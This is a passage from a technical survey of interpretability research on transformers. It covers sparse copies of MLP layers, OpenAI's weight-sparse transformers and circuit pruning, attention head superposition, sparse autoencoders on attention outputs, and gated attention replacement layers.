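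A second theorem shows that the assumption matters. If the inputs are Gaussian noise, spread equally in all directions, a mixture with fewer than $d/2$ active neurons cannot accurately copy even its own input, unless the number of possible expert combinations is exponentially large in $d$. For any one combination, the active neurons depend on fewer than half of the input's dimensions, and the choice of experts adds too little information about the rest.

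Boix-Adsera tested this on the middle MLP layers of Pythia-70M, Gemma-3-270M and Pythia-410M, using about 4 million tokens from Wikipedia. He trained two kinds of copy to match each layer's output: narrower dense MLPs, and mixtures of 10,000 or 100,000 one-neuron experts plus a small dense MLP. In some cases, a mixture explained as much of the variance as a dense copy with eight times as many active neurons. As a control, he repeated the training on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, and the mixtures had no significant advantage.

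The control shows that the success of a sparse copy depends on more than which input directions vary most, but not that the original layer contains separate experts. The theorem covers every linear function, even one whose matrix has no modular structure, because the sparsity comes from the inputs. Boix-Adsera describes MLPs as having a latent structure like a mixture of experts, but this structure may be in the text representations that reach the layer.

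This would also limit where a sparse copy can be trusted. If the copy relies on only a few features being present, it could fail on unusual text or after a researcher adds a large artificial vector to the residual stream, while the original MLP would process the input as before. The control does not measure this risk, because it used new copies trained on the Gaussian data instead of testing the copies trained on real text.

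The experiment measured variance explained but did not test whether the experts had clear meanings. The best copies kept a substantial dense part. With 256 active neurons, the Pythia-70M copy left 2.97 per cent of the variance unexplained when all of them belonged to sparse experts, and 2.28 per cent when half belonged to an always-active dense MLP. Skip transcoders and the Mixture of Decoders also benefit from a part that acts on every token. This could mean that some of an MLP's computation is dense, but Boix-Adsera has a simpler explanation for his result. The fully sparse version can represent everything the mixed version can, so its higher error probably means it is harder to train.

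## Making the weights sparse instead

A neuron that rarely fires can still be connected to every dimension of the residual stream. Suppose a neuron in a model with a 2,048-dimensional residual stream fires on one token in 10,000, always on the name of a chess opening. Its activation has a single clear meaning. But it has 2,048 incoming and 2,048 outgoing weights, so explaining why it fired means adding up 2,048 terms, and its output can affect every later neuron and head. A neuron with three incoming and two outgoing weights would be much easier to trace, even if it fired on every token.

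In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, uses "circuit sparsity" to mean that most of a model's features are not connected to most others. Jacobian SAEs and penalties on the connections between transcoders are meant to achieve this. Gao prefers to make most of the model's weights exactly zero, which guarantees few connections and leaves no interference weights. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread measured an interference weight in a trained transformer that linked "IN" to a token that never follows it in the training text, so the weight could only make the model's predictions worse.

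A limit on connections might also discourage polysemantic neurons. Suppose two unrelated features are each stored in their own channel (one entry of the residual stream) and each affect a different output channel. Two dedicated neurons need one incoming and one outgoing weight each, or four in total. One shared neuron also needs four, and it confuses the features. Sharing therefore saves a neuron but no weights, which helps in an ordinary layer but not when neurons are plentiful and non-zero weights are scarce. The argument fails if both features require the same output, because a shared neuron then needs only three weights.

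### Training with mostly zero weights

Gao and five colleagues at OpenAI tested this approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code, most of them with eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. After each optimiser step, they kept the same fraction of entries in every weight matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. The next step still computed gradients for all the weights, so a zeroed weight could become nonzero again if its update was large enough.

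In this work, L0 counts non-zero weights rather than active units. The researchers started with dense matrices and reduced L0 linearly to its target over the first half of training, or the first 80 per cent for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. This target also covered biases and token embeddings, so they could widen a model without adding non-zero weights.

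They also imposed mild activation sparsity by keeping only the largest quarter of the activations in the neurons, in the attention channels, and at each read from or write to the residual stream. This is far looser than the TopK limit in the Sparse Transformer. Some activation sparsity improved the results, but too much made them worse.

### Circuit sizes

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed it well enough. A circuit's nodes are single neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to a residual channel, and its edges are the non-zero weights between those nodes.

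The search gives each node a trainable number $\tau_i$. If $\tau_i$ is positive, the node keeps its activation $x_i$. Otherwise, its activation stays fixed at its average $\mu_i$ over the training text:

$$x_i \mapsto m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\mu_i, \qquad m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \tau_i > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training adjusts only these numbers, to minimise the task's cross-entropy plus a penalty for each node kept. The switch from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The usual target was a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent on the right token.

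At equal pretraining loss, a sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than a dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Fixing only the circuit's nodes at their average values severely reduced performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Counting edges somewhat exaggerates the difference. In a dense model, 10 input channels, 10 neurons and 10 output channels have 200 edges between them, however small most of the weights are. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on two-layer models trained on simple stories, but counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

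### How one circuit closes a quotation

The OpenAI circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to draw in full. Its first step uses two neurons in the first MLP layer, at the opening quotation mark. One detects quotation marks and is positive on both single and double marks. The other identifies the kind of mark and is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.

In the second step, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the kind as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so the head looks for an opening quotation mark whatever the current token is. Suppose the attention score is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 50 other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening mark a weight of

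$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+50} \approx 0.98 .$$

The head therefore copies almost the entire value from the opening mark, and the sign of that value determines which closing mark the model predicts. This circuit explains both where the head attends and what it copies, whereas transcoder circuits take the attention pattern as given.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's two channels to the rest of the network. Only some nodes had exactly one meaning over the whole training distribution.

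A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and another compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single open bracket in 10 tokens. The model should therefore close some long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the full model to make the opposite mistake. Correctly predicting such failures is stronger evidence for a circuit than its size or its accuracy on the original task.

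These examples are favourable because the team chose three tasks for their apparent simplicity. They spent about a day interpreting each circuit. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the description leaves out other components with 1,217 more edges. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less so than in dense models.

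### Capability, size and compute

Making more parameters zero while keeping the total number fixed produced smaller circuits but worse next-token predictions. Widening the model with the number of non-zero parameters (L0) fixed improved both, since the same number of connections could be arranged in more ways and each neuron had fewer of them. However, the researchers have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Training on more text lowered the pretraining loss but generally enlarged the circuits.

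On another measure of simplicity, however, circuits from models with fewer non-zero weights generally did worse. The team replaced each node's activation with one of two values, to test whether it carried more than a yes-or-no signal, and these circuits withstood the change less well. In the bracket circuit, for example, the strength of one channel represents the depth of nesting, so a label for when the channel is active would not fully explain it.

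Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. Graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on other work, and it cannot use its faster hardware efficiently when zeros are scattered among the weights. Training also computes gradients for weights that will remain zero. Better software could reduce the gap, but the OpenAI researchers do not expect weight-sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones or to match the capability of frontier models.

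### Bridges to a dense model

Because of this cost, the team also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates them back.

Training penalises errors in both translations. It also runs hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises any difference between their predictions and the dense model's. The two models therefore have to represent compatible information at each depth. Each hybrid crosses only once, because testing every mixture of sparse and dense layers would require $2^L$ combinations for $L$ layers.

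In a test on four-layer models, the researchers calculated how the activation of a sparse channel that identifies the kind of quotation mark would change if a double mark became a single one. They then used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Editing a second channel, which indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The bridges can evidently locate information that the dense model uses, but two edits are not enough to show that the dense model processes this information through the same circuit as the sparse one.

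The OpenAI team found that sparse and dense models have difficulty with largely the same tokens. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares the circuits of a dense transformer with those of one in which 75 per cent of the weights were zero, both trained to predict steps in short logical proofs. The circuits had few groups of connections in common, sometimes hardly more than random ones would. The most important attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. Two networks can perform the same step in different components, so low overlap does not prove that their algorithms differ, but it does mean that we can't assume a circuit found in one exists in the other.

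Another way to avoid training a sparse model from scratch is to rewrite the dense model's matrices. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each matrix $W$ as a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Each number passed between $A$ and $B$ is a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT2-small this way, then retrained the non-zero entries. The resulting model had a cross-entropy of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a weight-sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights.

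The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse training used 2.9 billion, though the first figure excludes GPT2-small's original training text. On two tasks, the two models' circuits were broadly similar in size. On the other two, removing the circuit harmed the decomposed model but hardly harmed the model trained from scratch, or even improved its performance. However, only about 68 per cent of the weights were zero, and the model trained from scratch lacked OpenAI's activation sparsity, so the comparison did not test the original method at its full sparsity. Yan and colleagues also warn against assuming that every unit is monosemantic.

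Simply deleting weights from a trained model can make its circuits larger instead of smaller, as happened in *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) when the smallest 70 per cent of an image classifier's weights were removed. The remaining weights had learned to work with the deleted ones, whereas in OpenAI's method the model keeps learning as weights are removed.

### Circuits that pruning creates

Searching for a small circuit can give a misleading answer. Drori tested the search on a nonsensical task, in which the model had to follow "when leo went to the woods," with "is" but follow the same sentence about Rita with "when". The model had never learned to do this, yet about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10. By choosing which of the model's many nodes to delete, the search can evidently create a behaviour that the full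 model does not have.

On the real task, one attention head in the full model attended from the last token to the person's name. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still gave the right output because the value nodes were active almost only on names, but it omitted the step by which the full model finds the name. Other nodes changed their meaning after pruning. One distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the original.

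Drori also tested circuits on sentences that differed slightly from those used to find them. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. All the sentences used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 met the loss target, but many of these produced circuits that used the second name in this way. Those circuits failed when both names had the same gender, while the full model was right in 81 per cent of such cases.

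These circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's because Drori set deleted nodes to zero rather than to their averages, which gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that averages might have been better, even though a circuit for choosing a pronoun would then have needed about 100 nodes. Normalisation may also make the circuits less faithful, because deleting nodes shrinks the residual stream and the final normalisation step then magnifies the small signal that remains. Holding the normalisation at its original scale made circuits much larger, and it improved their behaviour on new sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

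Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that weight-sparse training is. A commenter who works on decomposing model parameters proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch off. A circuit would pass only if it worked for every choice, so it couldn't depend on one convenient combination.

### Interpreting single weights

Researchers can study a sparse model without choosing a task or pruning a circuit. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs meant to identify such places, for example by checking whether the current token is "import" or "from".

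To test a program, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the program said it mattered. The share of the damage that this undid is the recovery $r$. They then restored the weight only in the other places, which gives the inverse $v$. The program's score is

$$\min(r,\;1-v).$$

If restoring the weight at the selected places undoes 90 per cent of the damage and restoring it elsewhere undoes 5 per cent, the score is 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its best program scored at least 0.75 and selected no more than half of all tokens. The second condition rules out programs that score 1 by selecting every token.

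They applied this test to OpenAI's code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's project, and the ordinary model Pythia-70M. They describe Drori's pair as a sparse core coupled to a dense output head, but Drori's post describes separate models trained with bridges between them. None of the post's results used the bridges. The table shows the share of sampled non-zero weights that passed the test on text the program's writer had not seen.

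| Model | One new sample of text | Reliably, over ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse and dense models still differ clearly under the stricter test, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models have no reliable description. The paper's summary gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent, which matches neither column. Changing the language model shifted the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

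Part of the difference may come from how large an effect each weight has. A dense model spreads its computation over so many weights that removing one usually has a tiny effect, which is hard to describe or measure. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models were reliably interpretable, while the dense models had hardly any weights with so large an impact. The test therefore shows that more of a sparse model's weights have an identifiable role of their own, but it provides little evidence about whether a dense model's weights have clear roles in combination.

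Most of the successful programs checked one token or its immediate neighbours. They could not express conditions such as being inside an unfinished quotation, so some weights may have a simple role that the method missed. A program also describes when a weight matters but not what the weight computes.

Even so, single weights can show distinctions that are not visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in the OpenAI model fired mainly on numbers and had nine non-zero incoming weights. The best programs for some of these weights selected one-digit numbers, while those for other weights selected two-digit or three-digit numbers. "Numbers" describes the neuron well, but its inputs divide that category into several parts, and a later layer that reads only the neuron's activation may be unable to tell them apart.

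## Why attention heads are harder to separate than neurons

A neuron's effect on a token depends on one number, its activation, and an L1 penalty or a TopK rule acts on that number. An attention head has no such number. Its output is $\sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,W_O W_V h_{t'}$, where both the weights $A_{t,t'}$ and the vectors that the head moves change with the text. An L1 penalty on the weights would have no effect, because they are never negative and always sum to one. A penalty on the length of the output would have an effect, but each head in GPT2-small moves a vector of 64 numbers, so its output could have the same length when it copies a digit in one text and a name in another.

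An attention head can't switch off by giving every position a weight of zero. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) notes that a head with no useful information to move normally puts its weight on the first token.

A "wider and sparser" attention layer could therefore be any of these:

- a layer with many more heads, of which only a few write to the residual stream at each position;
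- a layer whose heads have a lower rank, so that each can detect or copy fewer things;
- a layer whose heads attend to only a few positions;
- a layer in which a few recognisable features of two tokens account for the attention score between them.

Lowering the rank of the OV part to one restores a single activation. If $W_O W_V = u v^{\top}$, the head's output is

$$u \sum_{t'} A_{t,t'}\,(v \cdot h_{t'}),$$

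which is a number times the fixed vector $u$, as in a neuron. But the number now depends on every position that the head attends to, so explaining it still means explaining the attention pattern. In January 2024, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described early work on a wide attention block with "some sparsity regularization", and the team did not yet know what form this should take.

### Rules that one head cannot follow

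The case for wider attention layers depends on attention head superposition, the hypothesis that one attention behaviour is spread over several heads and one head takes part in several behaviours. The toy models use skip-trigrams, rules of the form "A … B predicts C", where B is the current token and A appeared earlier. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced both skip-trigrams and the division of a head into QK and OV parts.

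Suppose a model has to learn "0 … 1 predicts 4" and "0 … 2 predicts 5", and should assign 4 and 5 equal probability when 0 is absent. A head that attends to 0 raises 4 and 5 together, because the OV circuit's output depends only on the token it reads from, not on whether the current token is 1 or 2. Reading the answer from the current token doesn't work either, because an earlier 0 can only draw attention away from that token. When the current token is 1, the head would then predict 4 more strongly without the 0 than with it.

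Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which rules of this kind occurred more often than chance. As they report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), once there were more incompatible rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. At that point they did not know how the heads did it. A simpler model with two heads gave the answer, which appeared in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). The first head always attends to the current token and predicts as if 0 had occurred. The second attends to 0 if it can find one, and then adds nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels the first head. With a strength of 10, the contributions to the logits (the scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities) are:

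| Earlier token … current token | First head | Second head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | +10 for 4 | 0 | +10 for 4 |
| 0 … 2 | +10 for 5 | 0 | +10 for 5 |
| 3 … 1 | +10 for 4 | −10 for 4 | 0 |
| 3 … 2 | +10 for 5 | −10 for 5 | 0 |

With six tokens in the vocabulary, a logit of 10 for the right token and 0 for the other five gives the right token a probability of 99.98 per cent. Adding more rules that begin with 0 requires no more heads, and two heads can follow many such rules with zero loss.

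Studying one head alone can be misleading. In this example, someone who studied only the first head would wrongly conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1. Trained models are even harder to interpret because their rules are spread across heads instead of each head implementing one rule.

Whether this example shows superposition is less clear. In the toy models of MLPs, features overlapped because there was too little room for them, and the overlap caused errors, but the two heads here make no errors. After working out the algorithm, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they no longer felt certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description. A commenter on *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a forum post about a related model, objected more sharply that an algorithm can fail to line up with individual heads without being an approximation that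 squeezes in too many circuits. In the commenter's view, researchers may have described the task in the wrong terms, since a one-layer attention model is not a set of skip-trigrams.

The model in that post comes closer to superposition, because its heads do raise the scores of wrong completions. The right completion depends on two earlier tokens, as in "3 … 4 0". One head attends to the 3 and another to the 4, and each raises the score of every completion that goes with its token. If each adds 5, the completion for the pair (3, 4) gets 10 and the wrong ones get at most 5.

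### Five behaviours in two heads

The January 2024 model most closely resembles superposition in MLPs. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly made up five "true" attention behaviours, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A_i$ and sparse OV matrix $W_i$. The target was the sum of their outputs followed by a ReLU. The model had to reproduce this target with two heads, and it could learn only one set of weights, which mixed both the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

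Let $m_i$ be the pair of weights with which behaviour $i$ enters the two heads. Multiplying out the mixtures, the two heads together compute

$$\sum_{i,k} (m_i \cdot m_k)\; A_i X W_k ,$$

where $X$ contains the residual stream at all positions. The target has only the terms with $i = k$, each with a weight of one. The other terms are interference, in which the pattern of one behaviour moves the information that belongs to another. Its strength is the dot product of $m_i$ and $m_k$, just as the interference between two features in an MLP's toy model depends on the angle between their directions. If the five pairs were spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, neighbours would interfere with a weight of 0.31 and the others with a weight of −0.81, and the ReLU could remove some of the negative interference.

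The trained model arranged the five behaviours in a geometry that strongly reminded Anthropic of *Toy Models of Superposition*. This tended not to happen when the OV matrices were dense, presumably because the interference then reached every entry of the output.

But the model received the attention patterns instead of computing them. A mixture of patterns can have negative entries, which a real head cannot produce because its softmax gives only positive weights that sum to one. The experiment shows that two heads can usefully hold more than two behaviours if they are given suitable patterns. It does not show that a QK part can compute such patterns, or that language models contain separate behaviours for the heads to mix.

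### What the heads of GPT2-small do

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for several roles in the heads of a real model. For each layer they joined the vectors that its heads move, before the output matrix $W_O$ mixes them, and trained an SAE on the result. In GPT2-small this vector has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, so each SAE unit's decoder vector $d_i$ has a slice $d_{i,k}$ for every head $k$. The share of unit $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

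$$\frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}.$$

If a unit's slices have length 0.6 for one head, 0.2 for another and zero for the rest, the first head accounts for 75 per cent of the unit. The SAEs averaged 3 to 21 active units per token and recovered between 76 and 99 per cent of the loss, compared with setting the layer's output to zero. The researchers judged about 80 per cent of a sample of units interpretable.

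The paper then examines the ten units with the largest share in each of the model's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so the paper estimates that at least 90 per cent of heads have several unrelated roles. A test without the SAE confirmed one case. Head 2 in layer 10 seemed to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to predict the random-looking characters at the end of web addresses. Removing this head did more damage on both tasks than removing any other head in that layer.

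"At least" may be too strong, because whether ten units appear related does not prove whether a head has one role or several. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Its units include "board comes next" and hundreds like it, which seem related only to someone who knows the rule. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed such patterns in other heads.

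The SAEs did find distinctions that studying whole heads had missed. GPT2-small has two induction heads in layer 5 that had seemed redundant. The units of one suggested that it copies only after at least two matching tokens, for example completing "A B C … A B" with C. When the researchers changed the first matching token, that head's average attention to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43.

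In another case, a sentence says that John and Mary went shopping and then that John gave some milk to someone, whose name the model has to supply. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier work had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not identified what the signal encoded. The SAE units suggested that it records whether the name came before or after "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues replaced the outputs of two attention layers at the second "John" with outputs from prompts that had different names and extra filler text, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its preference for the right name. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

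### Several roles or superposition

A head can have several roles without being in superposition. For example, a head that moves a vector of 64 numbers can carry digits in some directions and web addresses in others without overlap, as long as it needs only one attention pattern at a time. The superposition hypothesis also requires that several heads share a behaviour, and there is now some evidence that they do.

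In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a sparse copy of an attention layer in which each unit moves information with its own mixture of the original heads' patterns. When they restricted each unit to the pattern of a single head, the copy usually needed two to four times as many active units for the same error, and its units more often linked unrelated tokens. This gap is large, even though a less flexible copy was bound to do somewhat worse. They say the result moderately increased their confidence in superposition. They also found signs of sharing between layers. One SAE trained on the values that heads in two layers carry needed about half as many active units as two separate SAEs did together. This is weaker evidence, because heads in two layers may carry the same information without performing a joint computation.

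Only some behaviours are spread across several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement layer with thousands of small heads, about a quarter of which each corresponded to several original heads.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix of a four-layer language model as a sum of rank-one pieces. They train the pieces so that only a few matter on any input, even when an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. The pieces in attention layers had specific, interpretable roles and typically spanned several heads, including the pieces for attending to the previous token. Unlike a transcoder, this method divides up the model's own weights, so the result does not depend on a replacement with a different form. But the model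 has only 67 million parameters, and the method does not favour pieces that stay within one head.

Larger models also seem to have few heads that perform a single operation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorts the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it serves. With the tokens that idle heads attend to by default excluded, the median head's main operation accounted for less than a quarter of its attention, though the exact share depends on how finely one divides the operations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that removing such a head has the same drawback as removing a polysemantic neuron, because it shows that the head matters but not what it matters for.

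### Why the head looked there

An SAE on attention outputs can trace a unit's activation back to its sources. Before the ReLU, and leaving out biases, a unit with encoder slices $w_k$ has the activation

$$\sum_k \sum_{t'} A^{k}_{t,t'}\,\big(w_k \cdot W^{k}_V h_{t'}\big),$$

where $k$ runs over the heads. Each term is the contribution of one head reading from one position. Like a transcoder circuit, the formula can show that "board" came from an earlier "blackboard", but not why the head attended to that word. In some tasks this leaves out nearly everything of interest. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, Jermyn and colleagues point out, all the interesting logic lies in choosing which answer to attend to.

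They also found that where a head attends is probably linked to what information it moves. They trained an SAE in the usual way and then fitted a single-head attention pattern to each of its units. Many of these units attended broadly or had several meanings, and they were substantially harder to interpret than units that learned the pattern and the content together.

The scores behind the attention pattern may have a simpler structure than the pattern itself. Franco and Crovella decomposed the QK matrix of each head in GPT2-small into its singular vectors. If one leaves out biases and scaling, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ becomes a sum of 64 terms,

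$$\sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j),$$

each of which compares one direction in the first token with one direction in the second. On sentences like the one about John and Mary, 20 or fewer terms, and often only two or three, accounted for the score. The way they count contributes to this. They discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, so positive and negative terms cancel. If 64 terms of equal size had random signs and 36 were positive, only eight would remain. Two or three is still a small number, but the result covers one task and only cases in which a head gave most of its attention to one token.

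The terms that matter vary with the input, so a head can use only a few for any one pair of tokens and still need nearly all of them over a whole text. This may be why He and colleagues could reduce the OV part of their small heads to one dimension but lost accuracy when they made the QK part smaller than in the original.

### The low-dimensional output

Attention layers cause another difficulty for wide sparse dictionaries, which has nothing to do with how heads share their work. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that the outputs of attention layers occupy far fewer dimensions than the residual stream has. They collected ten million output vectors, computed the singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much the vectors vary along each direction, and calculated the effective rank:

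$$\exp\!\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Effective rank is lower when singular values are less even. Four equal values give an effective rank of 4, while 7, 1, 1 and 1 give about 2.6. Across several model families and kinds of text, the effective rank of attention outputs was around 60 per cent of the full dimension, compared with around 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs needed only 39 per cent of their dimensions to recover 99 per cent of the loss, whereas MLP outputs needed 95 per cent.

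The output matrix $W_O$ accounts for much of this, because it shrinks the heads' outputs in some directions. Each of this model's 32 heads outputs 128 numbers, so together they can span all 4,096 dimensions only if no two heads write in overlapping directions. Wang and colleagues suggest that superposition makes such overlaps inevitable, although heads could also overlap for other reasons.

SAEs tend to have more dead units when the outputs they are trained on have low effective rank. Among published SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, those with the most dead units were trained on attention outputs and on the outputs of the last two MLP layers, which also have low effective rank. A likely reason is that SAE units start with random directions. If the outputs occupy 1,600 of 4,096 dimensions, only about 39 per cent of a random direction's squared length lies in the occupied subspace. Units that training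 turns into this subspace early respond more strongly and can then permanently keep the others out of the top $K$. Wang and colleagues consider the mechanism unresolved.

One remedy for dead units is to project the SAE's starting directions onto the subspace that the attention outputs occupy. In an SAE with a million units on the middle attention layer, 87 per cent of units were dead with the usual starting directions. Fewer than 1 per cent were dead when the projected directions were combined with an optimiser that updates only weights with a non-zero gradient. At this size, the projected directions alone still left many dead units, more than an established method that revives them with an extra loss term. But they gave a lower reconstruction error than that method, so the units it revived evidently contributed little.

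## Wider replacement layers for attention

Researchers have tried to copy attention layers the way transcoders copy MLP layers, by training a wider layer to predict the original's output from its input. The designs differ in what they use as a unit and in how a unit switches off. Switching off needs special handling because the softmax forces an ordinary head to attend to something.

### Gated attention blocks

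Mathwin, Akar and Sharkey (2024), in *Gated Attention Blocks*, kept ordinary heads, doubled their number and gave each one a gate. The gate of head $i$ takes a value between 0 and 1 for every pair of positions. To compute it, the head reads one number from the residual stream at the current position $t$ and another at the source position $t'$, and multiplies them:

$$g^i_{t,t'} = \mathrm{clamp}\big[(a_i\cdot h_t + \alpha_i)\,(c_i\cdot h_{t'} + \gamma_i)\big].$$

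The clamp turns negative results into 0 and results above 1 into 1. The gate then multiplies the attention weight, so the block's output is

$$\hat y_t = \sum_i \sum_{t'} g^i_{t,t'}\,A^i_{t,t'}\;W^i_O W^i_V\,h_{t'} .$$

The products of gates and attention weights don't have to sum to one, so a head whose gates are closed adds nothing.

Training starts from random weights and adjusts the gates together with the ordinary QK and OV weights. It minimises the squared difference between the two layers' outputs plus a penalty, which for each pair of positions is proportional to

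$$\Big(\sum_i \big(g^i_{t,t'}\big)^{0.6}\Big)^{1/0.6}.$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.59 for two half-open gates. An L1 penalty would be 1 in both cases. The exponent of 0.6 therefore favours using a single head for each pair of positions. As in SAEs, Mathwin and colleagues also normalise the value and output weights so that rescaling cannot lower the penalty.

They tested the method on skip-trigrams of a kind that one head cannot implement. Their largest original model had four heads and five rules. To decide whether a head implemented a rule by itself, they zeroed the other heads in every combination and checked whether the right completion still had the highest logit. Single heads implemented four of the rules, while the fifth depended on all four heads. In the gated copy, which had eight heads, each rule had its own head. Two smaller trained models gave the same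 result, as did models with hand-set weights.

All these models had one attention layer, no MLP and no information about token positions, and the researchers knew the rules in advance. They did not extensively test an ordinary layer with twice as many heads, or a gated one without the penalty. Eight heads are enough for each of the five rules to have its own, so the extra width alone might have separated them. The researchers observed informally that a weak penalty left rules spread over several heads and a very strong one stopped the block from learning any, which suggests that the penalty matters.

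The penalty also covers only heads that attend from the same position to the same source. In the toy model where the right completion depends on two earlier tokens, each head attends to a different token, so no pair of positions needs more than one open gate. A reader of the post described another case, in which a layer has to copy three kinds of information, each too large for a single head. Three heads can do this in overlapping pairs, with heads 1 and 2 for the first kind, 2 and 3 for the second, and 3 and 1 for the third. With six heads, each kind could have its own pair, and every head would be monosemantic. But both arrangements open two gates for every copy, so the penalty is the same. For a similar reason, the penalty doesn't stop one head from following several unrelated rules at different positions.

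Gates can also be part of a language model from the start. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares more than 30 variants of models with 1.7 and 15 billion parameters, and finds that a gate on each head's output consistently improves performance. These gates use a sigmoid, which never reaches exactly zero, and are meant to improve performance, so we can't conclude from this result whether the gated heads are easier to interpret.

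### Anthropic's attention replacement layer

Jermyn and colleagues, at Anthropic, tried to let training decide how large each head should be. They trained a layer with many heads to match the output of an original attention layer and penalised each head for the complexity of its two parts:

$$\big(\|W_{QK}\|_*\;\|W_{OV}\|_*\big)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \beta < 1 .$$

The symbol $\|W\|_*$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which is smaller when the matrix acts on fewer directions.

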